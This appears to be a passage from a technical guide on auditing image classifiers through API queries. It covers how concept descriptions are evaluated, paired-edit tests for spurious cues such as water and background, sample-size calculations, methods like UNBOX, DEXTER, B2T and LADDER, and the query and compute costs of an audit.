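To check a description, the auditor should both add and remove the thing it names. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (Akash, Bhusal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a method's top concepts are sufficient by inserting them to see if the prediction was restored, and whether they are necessary by deleting them to see if it was destroyed. On 500 ImageNet classes, the paper's method scored 0.973 for insertion and an older method, ICE, scored 0.907, so the two would have looked almost equally good on that test alone. For deletion, they scored 0.902 and 0.545.

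These experiments changed activations, but the distinction also applies to changes in pictures. If adding water to a picture of a snorkel on a table raises the probability, water helps. The same classifier's probability may still stay unchanged when sand replaces the sea in a diving picture, because the rest of that picture provides enough evidence.

Akash and colleagues also removed concepts that overlap with the class name before running their method. An auditor looking for spurious cues should do the same, because the concept "snorkel" will nearly always raise the snorkel probability and reveals little about what else raises it.

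### CoSy's test with generated pictures

Unlike UNBOX's three tests, *CoSy* runs the network on new pictures. Its AUC is the share of pairs in which a generated picture has a higher activation than a control photograph. The researchers checked this measure on class outputs, where they knew the right answer, using 50 generated pictures for each of 50 ImageNet classes.

Across four networks, the correct class names had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, and randomly chosen names averaged 0.44 to 0.49. The random names' scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 0.2. If these scores roughly followed a bell curve, about one random name in six would reach 0.7. An AUC of 0.7 for a single description is therefore weak evidence that the description is true of the classifier.

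The networks responded similarly to generated pictures and photographs of the same class, with slightly higher activations for the generated ones. This supports using generated pictures for ordinary scenes, but the classifier might still treat a generated picture of an unusual scene, such as a snorkel on a desert road, differently from a photograph of the same scene.

The prompt "Realistic photo of a close up of" produced the images most similar to ImageNet photographs, and "a painting of" produced the least similar. For a dataset of scenes, "photo of" worked best. Repeating the test with ten random seeds on six classes hardly changed the AUC, which averaged 0.998 with a standard deviation below 0.001. However, these repeats used correct class names, and scores so close to the maximum have little room to vary.

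### Using CoSy's scores on probabilities

The AUC suits an auditor because it depends only on which picture in each pair scores higher. Calculating it from the class probability or from its log-odds gives the same result, so saturation doesn't affect it as long as the API returns enough decimals to tell the scores apart.

Rounding causes problems because CoSy's formula counts a tie as a failure. Suppose ten of 50 generated pictures score 0.30, and the other 40 and all the controls round to 0.00. The formula gives an AUC of 0.20, which looks worse than chance, although no control scored higher than any generated picture. Counting each tie as half a success gives 0.60.

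CoSy's other score is the mean activation difference:

MAD = (average on generated pictures − average on controls) / standard deviation of the controls

The MAD can mislead when the auditor calculates it from probabilities, because nearly all the control probabilities are close to zero. If they average 0.001 with a standard deviation of 0.01, and the generated pictures average 0.05, the MAD is 4.9. Correct class names averaged 6.5 to 13.1 in CoSy's experiments, so 4.9 looks fairly good even though the classifier gives the class an average probability of only 5%. The auditor should use log-odds instead, or the earlier substitute for raw scores, and also report the average probability.

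Neither score is enough alone. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) compares measures from 19 evaluation methods and applies two sanity checks, the Missing Labels Test and the Extra Labels Test. AUC and MAD are among the common measures that fail these checks.

AUC can be misleadingly high when a description is too specific. Pictures of "a child wearing a red snorkel" may all score higher than the controls, giving an AUC of 1, even if the child and the colour make no difference. The auditor can detect this by removing one detail at a time. Looking only at the highest-scoring pictures can instead make a vague description seem accurate, because "an object outdoors" may fit every one of them.

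*DECODE* (2026), which concerns explanations of features inside networks, notes that measures of faithfulness can disagree about the same explanation. If a description gets a high AUC but removing the thing it names doesn't change the classifier's output probabilities, the auditor should report both results instead of averaging them.

### How descriptions go wrong

**The generator adds the real cue.** If an image generator puts the sea behind almost every snorkel, the word "snorkel" can score high even when the classifier responds only to water. The auditor can request snorkels in places where water is unlikely, such as on a wooden table. The prompt "a snorkel without water" is riskier because image generators often draw things the prompt says to leave out.

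Imperfect pictures also make real cues look weaker. If water raises the snorkel probability by 0.30, but 40% of the pictures meant to be dry still contain water, the measured difference between the wet and dry groups is only 0.18.

A test that uses the same generator as the search can repeat the search's mistakes. *LINE* (2026), a method for labelling neurons, generates pictures during its search and evaluates the result with CoSy, which also generates pictures. Testing with a different generator reduces this risk, though two generators trained on similar photographs may share biases.

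**The language model guesses a familiar class.** ImageNet's list of 1,000 class names is public, and UNBOX allows 1,000 steps. A language model that has memorized the list could try one name after another until the probability rises, then add related words such as "mask", "fins" and "reef". These words would match both the class name and the training images without revealing anything specific to the classifier.

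The auditor can check for this by asking the language model for five words about snorkels without giving it any scores, then running the same tests on them. If these words predict the classifier's scores as well as the words from the search do, the search has added nothing beyond what the language model could guess from the class name. The auditor can also try the search on the classifiers that Li and colleagues built with planted cues, particularly those with reversed stereotypes, where an obvious guess is wrong.

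Because UNBOX ranks each word by a single picture, a useless word can get onto its list by luck. If each useless word has a 2% chance of producing a picture that scores above 0.5, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 50 such words does. The stopping rule, which requires ten correct predictions in a row, gives the full descriptions some protection against this but doesn't protect the single words. Testing a description therefore requires pictures that weren't used to produce it.

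A search can fail because the cue has no name, as seems to have happened with UNBOX's search for "howler monkey". One sign of this is that repeated runs return unrelated words. If real photographs of the class score high while every generated description scores low, the search has probably missed something.

A poor score doesn't prove that such a description is false. MILAN, a neuron-labelling method, never averaged more than 0.65 in CoSy's main comparison, partly because it produced labels such as "white areas" that are hard for a generator to draw. To test for a texture directly, the auditor can take a picture that gets a high probability, cut it into tiles and shuffle them. This breaks up large shapes but keeps most of the texture. If the probability stays high, texture is a likely cause, even if nobody can name it. A drop is harder to interpret because the new edges between tiles may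 also lower the probability.

### A test procedure

In the evaluation by Li and colleagues, everything except the object and the attribute varies freely, which is a good way to find out whether a description works across many scenes. But attributes come in groups, so pictures of classrooms may also contain more children. To isolate the attribute, the auditor needs pairs of pictures that differ in nothing else. For the claim that water raises the snorkel probability, the full test could run as follows:

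1. Write down the prediction before generating any test pictures, including its size. For example, "adding water raises the snorkel probability by at least 0.10 on average".
2. Generate new pictures of snorkels from many different prompts, such as on a table, in a shop and on grass. Don't reuse anything from the search.
3. Edit each picture to add water and keep the rest unchanged. Make another version with gravel in the same place, as a control for the effect of editing.
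4. Inspect all the versions before seeing any scores. Discard a set if the water is missing or the edit has changed the snorkel.
5. Query the classifier with every version. Subtract the change caused by gravel from the change caused by water.
6. Start from new pictures of snorkels in the sea and replace the water with sand. Also query pictures of water without a snorkel, to find out whether water can trigger the class on its own.
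7. Repeat the test with a second image generator.
8. Send the same pictures to a second classifier. Then run the procedure on a classifier with a planted reliance on water, to confirm that it can detect one.

Ideally, the auditor knows that the second classifier doesn't rely on water, for example because they trained it on snorkels in many settings. If its snorkel probability also rises, the edit may have changed something besides the water, such as how clearly the snorkel stands out.

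| Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Water and gravel have the same effect | The classifier responds to the editing or to any change of background |
| The effect appears with only one generator | It depends on how that generator draws water or snorkels |
| Only the audited classifier responds to water | The cue is specific to that classifier |
| An ordinary second classifier responds equally | The cue is common to both, or the edit changed something else |
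| The planted reliance goes undetected | The test is too weak for a negative result to mean much |

With 100 starting pictures, the main comparison takes 300 queries, or 30 seconds at ten queries a second. Generating the pictures takes longer. In CoSy, making 150 pictures took about 12 minutes on three graphics cards, so 300 would take about 24 minutes at that rate.

### How many pictures are enough?

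The earlier example of a predictiveness score, 0.85, came from 17 correct predictions on only 20 pictures. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for the true rate:

[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share, n is the number of pictures, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.85 and n = 20, the interval runs from about 0.64 to 0.95. The description almost certainly does better than chance, but it could be mediocre or excellent. A rival description with 14 correct predictions out of 20 has an interval from 0.48 to 0.85, so we can't tell from this test which is better. With 170 correct out of 200, the interval narrows to between 0.79 and 0.89.

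For an average class probability, Hoeffding's inequality gives a safe sample size whatever the distribution of the scores. It limits the chance that the average of n independent values between 0 and 1 is off by t or more:

chance of such an error ≤ 2 × exp(−2nt²)

Testing n ≥ ln(40) / (2t²) pictures keeps the chance of an error of t or more to at most 5%. That means 185 pictures for an error below 0.10 and 738 for an error below 0.05. The queries for 185 pictures take less than 20 seconds.

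This bound is cautious because it allows for the worst case. If the probabilities in a pilot test have a standard deviation of 0.20, the usual approximation gives (1.96 × 0.20 / 0.10)², or about 16 pictures, for an error of 0.10. But a small pilot test can miss rare extreme probabilities, so the auditor should use more than 16.

Edited pairs further reduce the number of pictures needed to measure a change. Suppose snorkel probabilities vary between scenes with a standard deviation of 0.30, but the effect of adding water varies with a standard deviation of only 0.10. The difference between the averages has a standard error of 0.06 with 50 separate pictures in each group, but 0.014 with 50 pairs. Separate groups would need 18 times as many pictures for the same precision.

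All these calculations assume that the pictures are independent, but 50 pictures from one prompt may not be. If scores for pictures from the same prompt have a correlation of r, then n pictures, with m from each prompt, give about as much information as n / [1 + (m − 1) × r] independent ones. With r = 0.3, 200 pictures from four prompts are equivalent to only about 13 independent pictures, while 200 from 100 prompts are equivalent to about 154. More varied prompts can therefore improve the test more than extra pictures from the same prompts.

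An auditor who tests many words also has to allow for false alarms. Testing five words for each of 30 classes takes 150 tests. At the usual 5% level, about seven or eight words would pass by chance even if none had any effect. Dividing the 5% by 150 lowers the limit for each test to 0.033%. A word can meet this limit with as few as 13 independent edited pairs if the probability changes in the same direction in all of them.

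## Finding spurious cues and biased subgroups

An auditor looking for bias wants to know whether something irrelevant changes the prediction among pictures of the same thing. Take a classifier that separates waterbirds from landbirds. The auditor can combine each kind of bird with each background and compare the average waterbird probability, as in this invented example:

| Bird | On a lake | In a forest | Effect of the background |
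|---|---|---|---|
| Duck | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| Sparrow | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.37 |

The averages are all on the correct side of 0.5, but those for ducks in forests and sparrows on lakes are close to it, so most of the errors will fall in those two subgroups. With 50 pictures of each kind, the test takes 200 queries. But the auditor has to suspect the background before running it.

### Waterbirds and CelebA

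Researchers usually test methods for finding spurious cues on two datasets where the cue is already known. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the first, Waterbirds, by pasting birds from one photograph collection onto backgrounds from another. They put most waterbirds on water and most landbirds on land, so only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land. The second is CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, which they used with hair colour (blond or dark) as the class and gender as the cue. Of its 162,770 training pictures, 1,387 show blond men.

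Errors in groups this small barely change average accuracy. If a group makes up 1.2% of the pictures, misclassifying 40% of it lowers the average by only about half a percentage point. Sagawa and colleagues therefore report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subgroup where the classifier does worst. With ordinary training, their ResNet-50 averaged 97.3% on Waterbirds but got 60.0% in the worst group. On CelebA it averaged 94.8% but got 41.1% in the worst group. It classified at least 99.9% of the training pictures correctly even in the worst groups, so the weakness showed up only on new pictures.

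### How UNBOX changes its search

A search for the single best description tends to miss cues like these. The best description of a waterbird will probably name one, such as a duck. The image generator may then draw a lake behind the duck without being told to, in which case the water raises the probability but never appears in the text. Carnemolla and colleagues add that a search over a whole class can average such cues out. They change UNBOX in four ways:

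1. The search starts from "a picture of a bird" for Waterbirds and "a picture of a celebrity" for CelebA. The auditor needs to know the classifier's field but not its classes.
2. Both thresholds rise from 0.01 to 0.9. With two classes, almost any bird scores above 0.01 for either, so the old thresholds would accept nearly everything.
3. Whenever a picture scores high, LLaVA looks at it and returns five short descriptions of visible details.
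4. The program pools these descriptions over the whole search and ranks them by how often they occur.

The ranking produced "branch" for landbirds and "water" for waterbirds, which fits the planted backgrounds.

Frequency alone is weak evidence, however. If branches appear in 60% of the high-scoring pictures and also in 60% of the low-scoring ones, they probably have nothing to do with the score. In the published procedure, LLaVA describes only the high-scoring pictures. An auditor could have it describe the low-scoring ones too and rank each term by the difference in frequency between the two groups, which takes no extra queries to the classifier.

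Both words could also come from the image generator's habits, such as drawing songbirds on branches, so they still need the duck-and-sparrow test.

### Examples from ImageNet

Carnemolla and colleagues also looked for spurious cues in the ordinary UNBOX searches. Besides the water for "snorkel" and the typing scenes for "space bar", they report that ViT-B/16 often responds to straight lines for "horizontal bar", a piece of gymnastics equipment, and to classrooms and notice boards for "library". In ResNet-50, outdoor sports scenes raise the probability of "baseball player", and background vegetation raises the probability of "daisy".

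They based these readings on the high-scoring pictures, the five words for each class, and Grad-CAM maps. An auditor with only an API can't make Grad-CAM maps. The maps matter most for "horizontal bar", where they often highlighted the edge of an unrelated object. With queries alone, the auditor could erase that edge or send pictures of a broom handle on a plain background.

"Daisy" and "library" are surprising examples because they are among the 15 classes, out of 30, without known spurious cues. The 30 classes come from the earlier *DEXTER* experiments, in which Carnemolla and colleagues used existing annotations of a network's five strongest features for each class. In those 15 classes, all five features belonged to the class itself. The annotations describe a specially trained, more robust ResNet-50, so the two networks that UNBOX examined may have picked up extra cues. The readings could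 also be wrong, and Carnemolla and colleagues report no edited pictures that would show which explanation is right.

### DEXTER runs a similar search with gradients

DEXTER is the nearest comparison for what access to the weights is worth, because it too finds its words without photographs. It replaces UNBOX's written feedback with a real gradient:

1. The program starts with "a picture of a" followed by a blank.
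2. BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, proposes a word. A list of 768 adjustable numbers, placed in front of the sentence, steers its choice.
3. Stable Diffusion draws the completed sentence, and the classifier returns the class probability P.
4. The program calculates the loss, −log P, and passes its derivatives back through the classifier, the image generator and BERT to the 768 numbers. It changes only those numbers.

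Choosing a word is normally an all-or-nothing step with no useful derivative. DEXTER uses the Gumbel-softmax, which picks one word at random according to BERT's scores but still provides an approximate gradient.

Even so, the gradient that reached the 768 numbers was too small for the search to work reliably. Carnemolla and colleagues therefore had the program store the best word so far and push BERT towards it. The program ranks each word by its average loss over all the times it has come up, so a single picture with an unusually low loss can't decide the result. In one search for "patio", the stored word was "head" at first, then later "house", "courtyard", "terrace" and finally "patio".

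The memory made a large difference, as it seemed to in UNBOX. With several blanks per sentence, the classifier assigned the target class to 75% of the pictures drawn from the final words, compared with 12% without the memory.

To find cues, Carnemolla and colleagues ran the one-blank version four times per class and barred words that earlier runs had found. The results were:

- **Landbird:** fence, woods, jungle, backyard
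- **Waterbird:** seas, sea, lake, harbor
- **Blond:** woman, person, head, girl

The bird lists contain background terms but no birds. The "blond" list is less specific, since "person" and "head" fit every picture in CelebA, but "woman" and "girl" point to the known cue.

DEXTER can also write a report on a class from captions of the pictures it generates. To check these reports, Carnemolla and colleagues took the most important visual detail from each, added it to the prompt "a picture of a" plus the class name, and generated 100 pictures. Across the 30 classes, the share of pictures that the classifier assigned to the right class rose from 64.7% to 81.1%, with increases for 20 classes and decreases for three. For "rifle", adding people in dark clothing lowered the share by 17 percentage points.

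An auditor can run this test with queries alone, but the test needs a control. "Space bar" rose from 6% to 57% and "hockey puck" from 0% to 79%. Such low starting values suggest the generator may not have drawn the object properly from its name. The added detail may have corrected the drawing without revealing anything about the classifier. Measuring the effect only on pictures that clearly show the object would separate the two explanations.

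In another experiment, Carnemolla and colleagues trained two classifiers to tell people in their twenties from people in their fifties. The training data for one had too many men in the younger class and too many women in the older one, while the data for the other had equal numbers. People rated DEXTER's reports 4.0 out of 5 on average, but they already knew which classifier was biased. The report on the biased younger class lists too many men, but also biases in skin tone and facial features that nobody had planted. An auditor who didn't know which bias had been planted couldn't have told which of the three to believe.

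### B2T and LADDER start from the classifier's mistakes

*Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation* (Kim, Mo and colleagues, 2023) describes Bias-to-Text (B2T), which needs correctly labelled photographs but only the classifier's predicted class for each. B2T uses a captioning model to describe the photographs that the classifier got wrong, then extracts the most common keywords. It uses CLIP to calculate how much more each keyword resembles the wrongly classified photographs than the correctly classified ones. For waterbirds, "bamboo forest" scored 3.61 and "bird" scored −0.09, so B2T keeps "bamboo forest" and drops "bird". UNBOX's frequency ranking lacks this comparison. B2T's keywords are associated with errors, so for "blond" it returns "man", whereas DEXTER returns "woman". On ImageNet, B2T found that a classifier tends to mistake ants on flowers for bees.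 Kim and colleagues warn that captioning models may do badly on medical and satellite images, and they leave the final judgement to a person.

*LADDER* (Ghosh, Syed and colleagues, 2024) compares the classifier's activations on correctly and wrongly classified images. It maps the difference into CLIP's space, or that of a similar medical model, and retrieves the captions or radiology reports that match it best. GPT-4o proposes cues from these sentences, and LADDER checks whether accuracy falls on images without each cue. In chest X-rays, the classifier recognized about 98% of collapsed lungs in patients with a chest tube and 31% in those without. The tube is part of the treatment, so the classifier did worst on patients who hadn't yet received it. Because LADDER works from text, it can also search image metadata, where it found a 19.5-point accuracy gap between mammograms of patients aged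 70 or over and the rest. LADDER uses activations from inside the network and retrains the final layer, although Carnemolla and colleagues list it as needing no weights.

### From words to a repaired classifier

Carnemolla and colleagues scored the words that UNBOX found by using them to repair a classifier, following B2T. CLIP compares every training image with the words for each class. This splits waterbirds and landbirds each into two groups, images that match their own class's words better and exceptions that match the other class's words better, for four groups in total.

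The researchers then train a classifier with group DRO (distributionally robust optimization), the method that Sagawa and colleagues studied. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over all pictures, while group DRO minimizes the loss of the worst group:

minimize max[L(1), L(2), L(3), L(4)]

Here L(g) is the average loss in group g. Suppose three groups have a loss of 0.1 and the fourth, with 1.2% of the pictures, has a loss of 0.9. The ordinary average is 0.11, and improving the fourth group would barely lower it. Group DRO instead minimizes the largest group loss, which is 0.9 in this example.

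The table gives the accuracies (%) that Carnemolla and colleagues report. CNC is a training method that infers the groups without using words.

| Source of the groups | Waterbirds: worst group | Waterbirds: average | CelebA: worst group | CelebA: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 62.6 | 97.3 | 47.7 | 94.9 |
| CNC | 88.5 | 90.9 | 88.8 | 89.9 |
| UNBOX | 88.6 | 91.0 | 90.0 | 90.9 |
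| DEXTER | 90.5 | 92.0 | 91.3 | 91.7 |
| B2T | 90.7 | 92.1 | 90.4 | 93.2 |
| LADDER | 92.4 | 93.1 | 89.2 | 89.8 |
| True group labels | 89.9 | 91.5 | 90.0 | 93.3 |

Repairing the classifier with the words UNBOX finds raises worst-group accuracy by 26 percentage points on Waterbirds and 42 on CelebA, close to the accuracy reached by training with the true group labels. UNBOX needs no photographs to find the words, but the repair uses the whole labelled training set, so an auditor with only API access would have to leave it to the company that owns the data.

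The LADDER row in the table doesn't match its source. In their main comparison, Ghosh and colleagues report 91.4 for Waterbirds and 88.9 for CelebA, compared with 69.1 and 62.2 for ordinary training. LADDER's gain on CelebA is therefore 27 points, not the 42 that the table implies.

### What the accuracies reveal about the words

These figures measure the words only indirectly. CLIP assigns each picture to a group, and words that roughly separate land from water are enough for that. Someone who guessed "forest" and "lake" from the dataset's name would probably do about as well without sending any queries. Carnemolla and colleagues report no such control, and CNC, which uses no words, gets within 0.1 points of UNBOX on Waterbirds.

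The training settings can matter more than the words. The four methods that find words differ by less than four points on Waterbirds. When Sagawa and colleagues trained with the true groups and standard settings, worst-group accuracy was 76.9% on Waterbirds and 41.1% on CelebA, and the CelebA figure was no better than with ordinary training. The network fitted every training picture almost perfectly, so the training data had no worst group left to improve. Stopping training early raised the figures to 86.0% and 88.3%.

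B2T and DEXTER even outperform the true group labels on both datasets. Kim and colleagues suggest that the true labels contain errors, but chance could also plausibly explain this, since results with the true labels have a reported spread of 1.3 points on Waterbirds and 1.5 on CelebA.

Checking how well the words sort the pictures would be more direct. In *DEXTER*, Carnemolla and colleagues did this with the F1 score, which is high only if a method finds most of a group and puts few wrong pictures in it. DEXTER's words scored 0.99 for one class and 0.76 for the other, and B2T's scored 0.99 and 0.75. When the researchers ran the search once and took its five most frequent words, the second score fell to 0.66. UNBOX also ranks by frequency, though it counts details in captions, so its words would be worth checking the same way.

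DEXTER beats UNBOX by 1.9 points on Waterbirds and 1.3 on CelebA, so access to the weights seems to add little accuracy here. On the 30 ImageNet classes, UNBOX's words matched the class names better than DEXTER's did. But UNBOX uses a newer image generator and a far larger language model, which may partly compensate for its lack of gradients. The clearer benefit of gradients is speed. DEXTER takes about ten minutes per class on three H100 graphics cards, while an UNBOX search that ran for all 1,000 steps would take about four hours on two.

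### From a cue to evidence of harm

Suppose "water" has passed the paired tests described earlier. The auditor can then conclude that, for ducks in generated pictures, replacing the lake with a forest lowers this classifier's waterbird probability by 0.43 on average. This shows that the classifier relies on the background, but not how often it is wrong in use or whether anyone is worse off.

To measure the errors, the auditor needs real photographs from the setting where the company uses the classifier, with independently checked labels. The relevant figure is the error rate in each subgroup at the company's own cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.5, a drop in probability from 0.55 to 0.45 changes the decision, but a larger drop from 0.99 to 0.80 does not.

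A random sample must be very large to test a small subgroup. Estimating a subgroup's accuracy to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, can take about 385 photographs of that subgroup. If blond men are as rare as in CelebA's training set, a random sample would need about 45,000 photographs to include that many. An auditor can use far fewer by looking for blond men deliberately, as long as the chosen pictures aren't unusually easy or difficult to classify.

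A classifier that gets blond men's hair colour wrong half the time is faulty, but even a large difference in accuracy harms people only if a decision depends on it. The chest-tube result is more worrying because it comes from real X-rays and concerns untreated patients. Patients with tubes may also have larger and more visible collapses, so the auditor should compare patients with collapses of similar size.

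If the gap remains, the auditor has to find out what the hospital does with the output. A missed collapse could delay treatment if the classifier decides which scans a radiologist reads first, but might make no difference if a radiologist reads every scan promptly. To show harm, the auditor would need records of waiting times and outcomes for the patients the classifier missed. Similarly, SAIA found that YOLOv8 relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians, and showing harm from this would require records of pedestrians that a vehicle failed to detect away from crosswalks, and of what the vehicle did next.

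## Choosing a method for a given budget

An audit takes queries to the classifier, computing time for image generators and language models, and hours of people's time to check pictures and words. Researchers usually report the queries or the computing time but leave out the hours of checking. Methods differ a lot in how much of each they need. Training a copy of the classifier takes millions of queries, while an UNBOX search takes far fewer but can occupy two expensive graphics cards for hours.

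### What each method needs

In the table, P marks a published figure and A marks one calculated from published figures. A GPU-hour is one graphics card running for one hour. Waiting times assume ten queries a second.

| Method | What it needs besides queries | Queries | Computing or waiting time | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired test of one suspected cue | A suspicion | 300 (A) | 1.2 GPU-hours (A) | The cue's effect on the probability |
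| Hide and Seek | Photographs and a list of concepts | 100 per concept (A) | 10 seconds of queries (A) | A ranking of the concepts |
| OCCAM | Photographs | 6 per photograph with five concepts (A) | Under a second of queries (A) | The drop for each named concept |
| Kernel SHAP | A photograph | 500 (P) | 50 seconds (A) | A heat map |
| LIME | A photograph | 1,000 (P) | 100 seconds (A) | A heat map |
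| RISE | A photograph | 4,000 to 8,000 (P) | 7 to 13 minutes (A) | A heat map |
| SAIA | The class name and a photograph collection | 40 to 80 for its self-tests (A), plus its experiments and retrieval | 20 to 80 minutes on one consumer card (A) | A sentence about one class |
| UNBOX | Nothing | Up to 1,000 per class (P), plus word tests | Up to 8.3 GPU-hours per class (A) | Five words per class |
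| Vocabulary scan | A word list | 20,000 for all classes, plus 200 per class (A) | Up to 83 GPU-hours, plus 0.8 per class (A) | Ranked words for every class |
| XDream | An image generator with latent codes | 10,000 per class (P) | 17 minutes (A) | A picture |
| Training a copy | Nothing | 2 to 20 million (P) | 2.3 to 23 days (A) | A network to study |
| DEXTER | The classifier's weights | Not limited by an API | 0.5 GPU-hours per class (A) | Words |

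The times for Hide and Seek and OCCAM exclude the time spent running those methods' other models on the auditor's machine. The scan's computing time is an upper limit because a picture alone must take less than the 15 seconds needed for a whole UNBOX step, which includes one picture.

The SAIA row gives no number for retrieval. With ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, it takes several hundred times as many queries as the self-tests.

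### The UNBOX bill

Carnemolla and colleagues use one H100 graphics card for the pictures and the classifier and a second for the language model. At 15 seconds per step, a search that runs for all 1,000 steps takes 4.2 hours, or 8.3 GPU-hours across the two cards. For 1,000 classes, the maximum is about 8,300 GPU-hours, or almost six months on both cards.

Searches that stop early use less compute, but Carnemolla and colleagues don't report the average number of steps. A search that ended after 200 steps would take 50 minutes and 1.7 GPU-hours. They ran every search three times, on 30 classes and two classifiers, so their main ImageNet experiment could have taken up to 1,500 GPU-hours.

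Each single-word test adds a picture and a query but no call to the language model. If a search saves 100 descriptions and each contains three words that the program hasn't tested before, the tests add 300 queries. If the program instead retests ten words from every description, a search that saves all 1,000 descriptions adds 10,000 queries. The paper doesn't say whether the program retests words, or whether the 15 seconds include the word tests.

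Extra graphics cards can't do much to speed up the search for a single class, because each new description depends on the last score, but they let the auditor search several classes at once. Several searches might also be able to share the same two cards, which would reduce the GPU-hours per class. FLUX runs for only one step per picture, so the first card probably sits idle while the language model writes.

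### What the queries cost

Prices for ready-made labelling services give a sense of what queries cost, though a company that sells its own classifier can charge whatever it likes. In July 2026, AWS's *Amazon Rekognition pricing* listed $1.00 per 1,000 images for the first million a month, $0.80 for the next four million and $0.60 for the 30 million after that. In September 2025, Google Cloud's *Cloud Vision pricing* listed the first 1,000 images a month as free, then $1.50 per 1,000 up to five million and $1.00 per 1,000 beyond that. Oracle's *AI Vision Pricing* has an example at $0.25 per 1,000.

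The last two columns compare a limit of ten queries a second with an invented limit of 1,000 a day.

| Job | Queries | AWS | Google Cloud | Oracle | Time at ten a second | Time at 1,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired test of one cue | 300 | $0.30 | Free | $0.08 | 30 seconds | 1 day |
| UNBOX, one class | 1,000 | $1 | Free | $0.25 | 4.2 hours | 1 day |
| Vocabulary scan, first pass | 20,000 | $20 | $29 | $5 | 33 minutes | 20 days |
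| RISE, 50 photographs | 400,000 | $400 | $599 | $100 | 11 hours | 1.1 years |
| UNBOX, 1,000 classes | 1 million | $1,000 | $1,499 | $250 | 28 hours, with 300 H100s | 2.7 years |
| Training a copy | 20 million | $13,200 | $22,499 | $5,000 | 23 days | 55 years |

H100 rental prices vary by provider and contract. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, a full UNBOX search for one class costs $25 in computing and $1 in AWS queries, or $25,000 and $1,000 for 1,000 classes. The language model is therefore the best place to start making UNBOX cheaper, because queries are only a small part of the total cost.

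At AWS's image price, explaining one photograph costs 50 cents with SHAP and $5 with LIME, based on the 500 and 5,000 queries that Rawal and colleagues give for the two methods. That is affordable for a few dozen photographs, but explaining 10,000 in one month with SHAP would cost $4,200. Rawal and colleagues call methods like these "prohibitively expensive" to run through an API, though they have large language models in mind.

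The comparison changes when the classifier's owner pays by the hour. AWS charges $4 for each hour that a customer-trained classifier is available, whether or not anyone sends it pictures. UNBOX sends about one picture every 15 seconds, so a 4.2-hour search costs about $17. In one of AWS's examples, a classifier handles 10,000 pictures an hour. At that speed, a scan of 20,000 words sends 20 times as many queries as the search but takes only two hours and costs $8, provided the auditor makes all the pictures before the owner switches the classifier on.

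### The cost of people

Suppose UNBOX returns five words for each of 30 classes. The paired test uses 300 pictures per word, or 45,000 in all. The queries cost $45 on AWS. Someone should also look at every picture before seeing the scores, which would take 125 hours at an assumed ten seconds per picture. For 1,000 classes, this would take about 4,200 hours, or roughly two years of full-time work.

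Hiring outside reviewers doesn't eliminate the cost of review. According to AWS's *Amazon Augmented AI*, reviews through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, are priced per object and per reviewer, and AWS recommends several reviewers for each object. With three reviewers per picture, the 45,000 pictures require 135,000 paid reviews.

An auditor can save effort by dropping some words before testing them fully. A word that names the class needs no test if the auditor is only looking for spurious cues, and a trial with ten pictures will remove many words that scored well by luck. A vision-language model can also do the first inspection, with a person checking a random sample of its decisions.

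For one class, three UNBOX searches would cost up to about $75 in computing and $3 in queries. Testing five words takes about 6 GPU-hours, or $18, and $1.50 in queries, for a subtotal of just under $100. Inspecting the 1,500 test pictures takes a little over four hours, which adds $83 at $20 an hour.

### When the rate limit decides

Most APIs limit how fast a customer can send requests, and the limit depends on the product. Google Cloud allows 1,200 requests a minute for Agent Platform Vision (*Quotas*) and 1,800 for Product Search, which finds matching products in pictures. Both limits apply to a whole project, so using a second computer doesn't help, but customers can raise some quotas up to a maximum.

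Rate limits like these don't affect UNBOX on one class, since it sends about four queries a minute. At 1,200 queries a minute, a scan would take under 20 minutes, a single full gradient in pixels (536,406 queries) would take seven and a half hours, and training a copy with 20 million queries would take 12 days.

A daily limit matters much more. With 1,000 queries a day, the auditor can still test three cues or run OCCAM on 150 photographs daily. RISE on 50 photographs would take over a year, although the queries would cost only $400. Training a copy is infeasible, however large the budget. Under a limit this tight, the best methods choose each picture carefully, and spending more on language models to save queries is worthwhile.

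Free allowances also set a limit. Google Cloud's 1,000 free images a month cover three paired tests, while one RISE map with 8,000 masks would take eight months. AWS offers new customers up to $200 in credits, enough for 200,000 images. That would pay for a 20,000-word scan and the repeat pictures for 900 classes.

### A decision sequence

The order below puts the questions that save the most money first.

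1. If the auditor already suspects a cue, they should test it directly. The paired test costs 300 queries, and no search can answer the question more cheaply.
2. If the auditor has photographs of the class, they should start with OCCAM, adding the control that erases a random region of the same size. Fifty photographs take 300 queries, or 550 with the control, and the result already has names attached. Heat maps make sense when the auditor needs to know where in the picture the cue is and can't name it.
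3. Without photographs, the next question is what the API returns. With the full list of probabilities, one picture gives information about every class, which favours a scan. With one class's probability, UNBOX gets everything it uses. With only labels, UNBOX gets no signal until the label changes, so the auditor should generate many pictures per description and count labels. A scan still works, but each picture gives information about only one class.
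4. The number of classes decides between a search and a scan. If every UNBOX search runs to its limit, the scan needs less computing from about 12 classes upwards, even on the cautious assumption of 15 seconds a picture. For one or two classes, a search is cheaper.
5. Known class names allow cheaper methods. SAIA needs the name, and so does PromptAttack, which can cover five properties of a scene with 16 well-chosen prompts. If the classes are called "B17" and "B18", the auditor is left with UNBOX or a scan.
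6. If the cue is probably a texture or a fine colour pattern, searching in words is likely to waste money, as it did for "howler monkey". An XDream search costs about $10 in AWS queries per class and doesn't depend on vocabulary. Its pictures still need a person to interpret them, so photographs with shuffled tiles are the better choice where the auditor has any.

The fourth step is the riskiest because the scan is untested. Before relying on it, an auditor should test it with a few hundred words on a classifier with a planted cue, which costs well under a dollar in queries.

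SAIA is probably the best value for a single named class when photographs are available. At the rate Li and colleagues give, the usual two to four rounds cost roughly $0.60 to $1.20 in language-model fees.

### What more access would save

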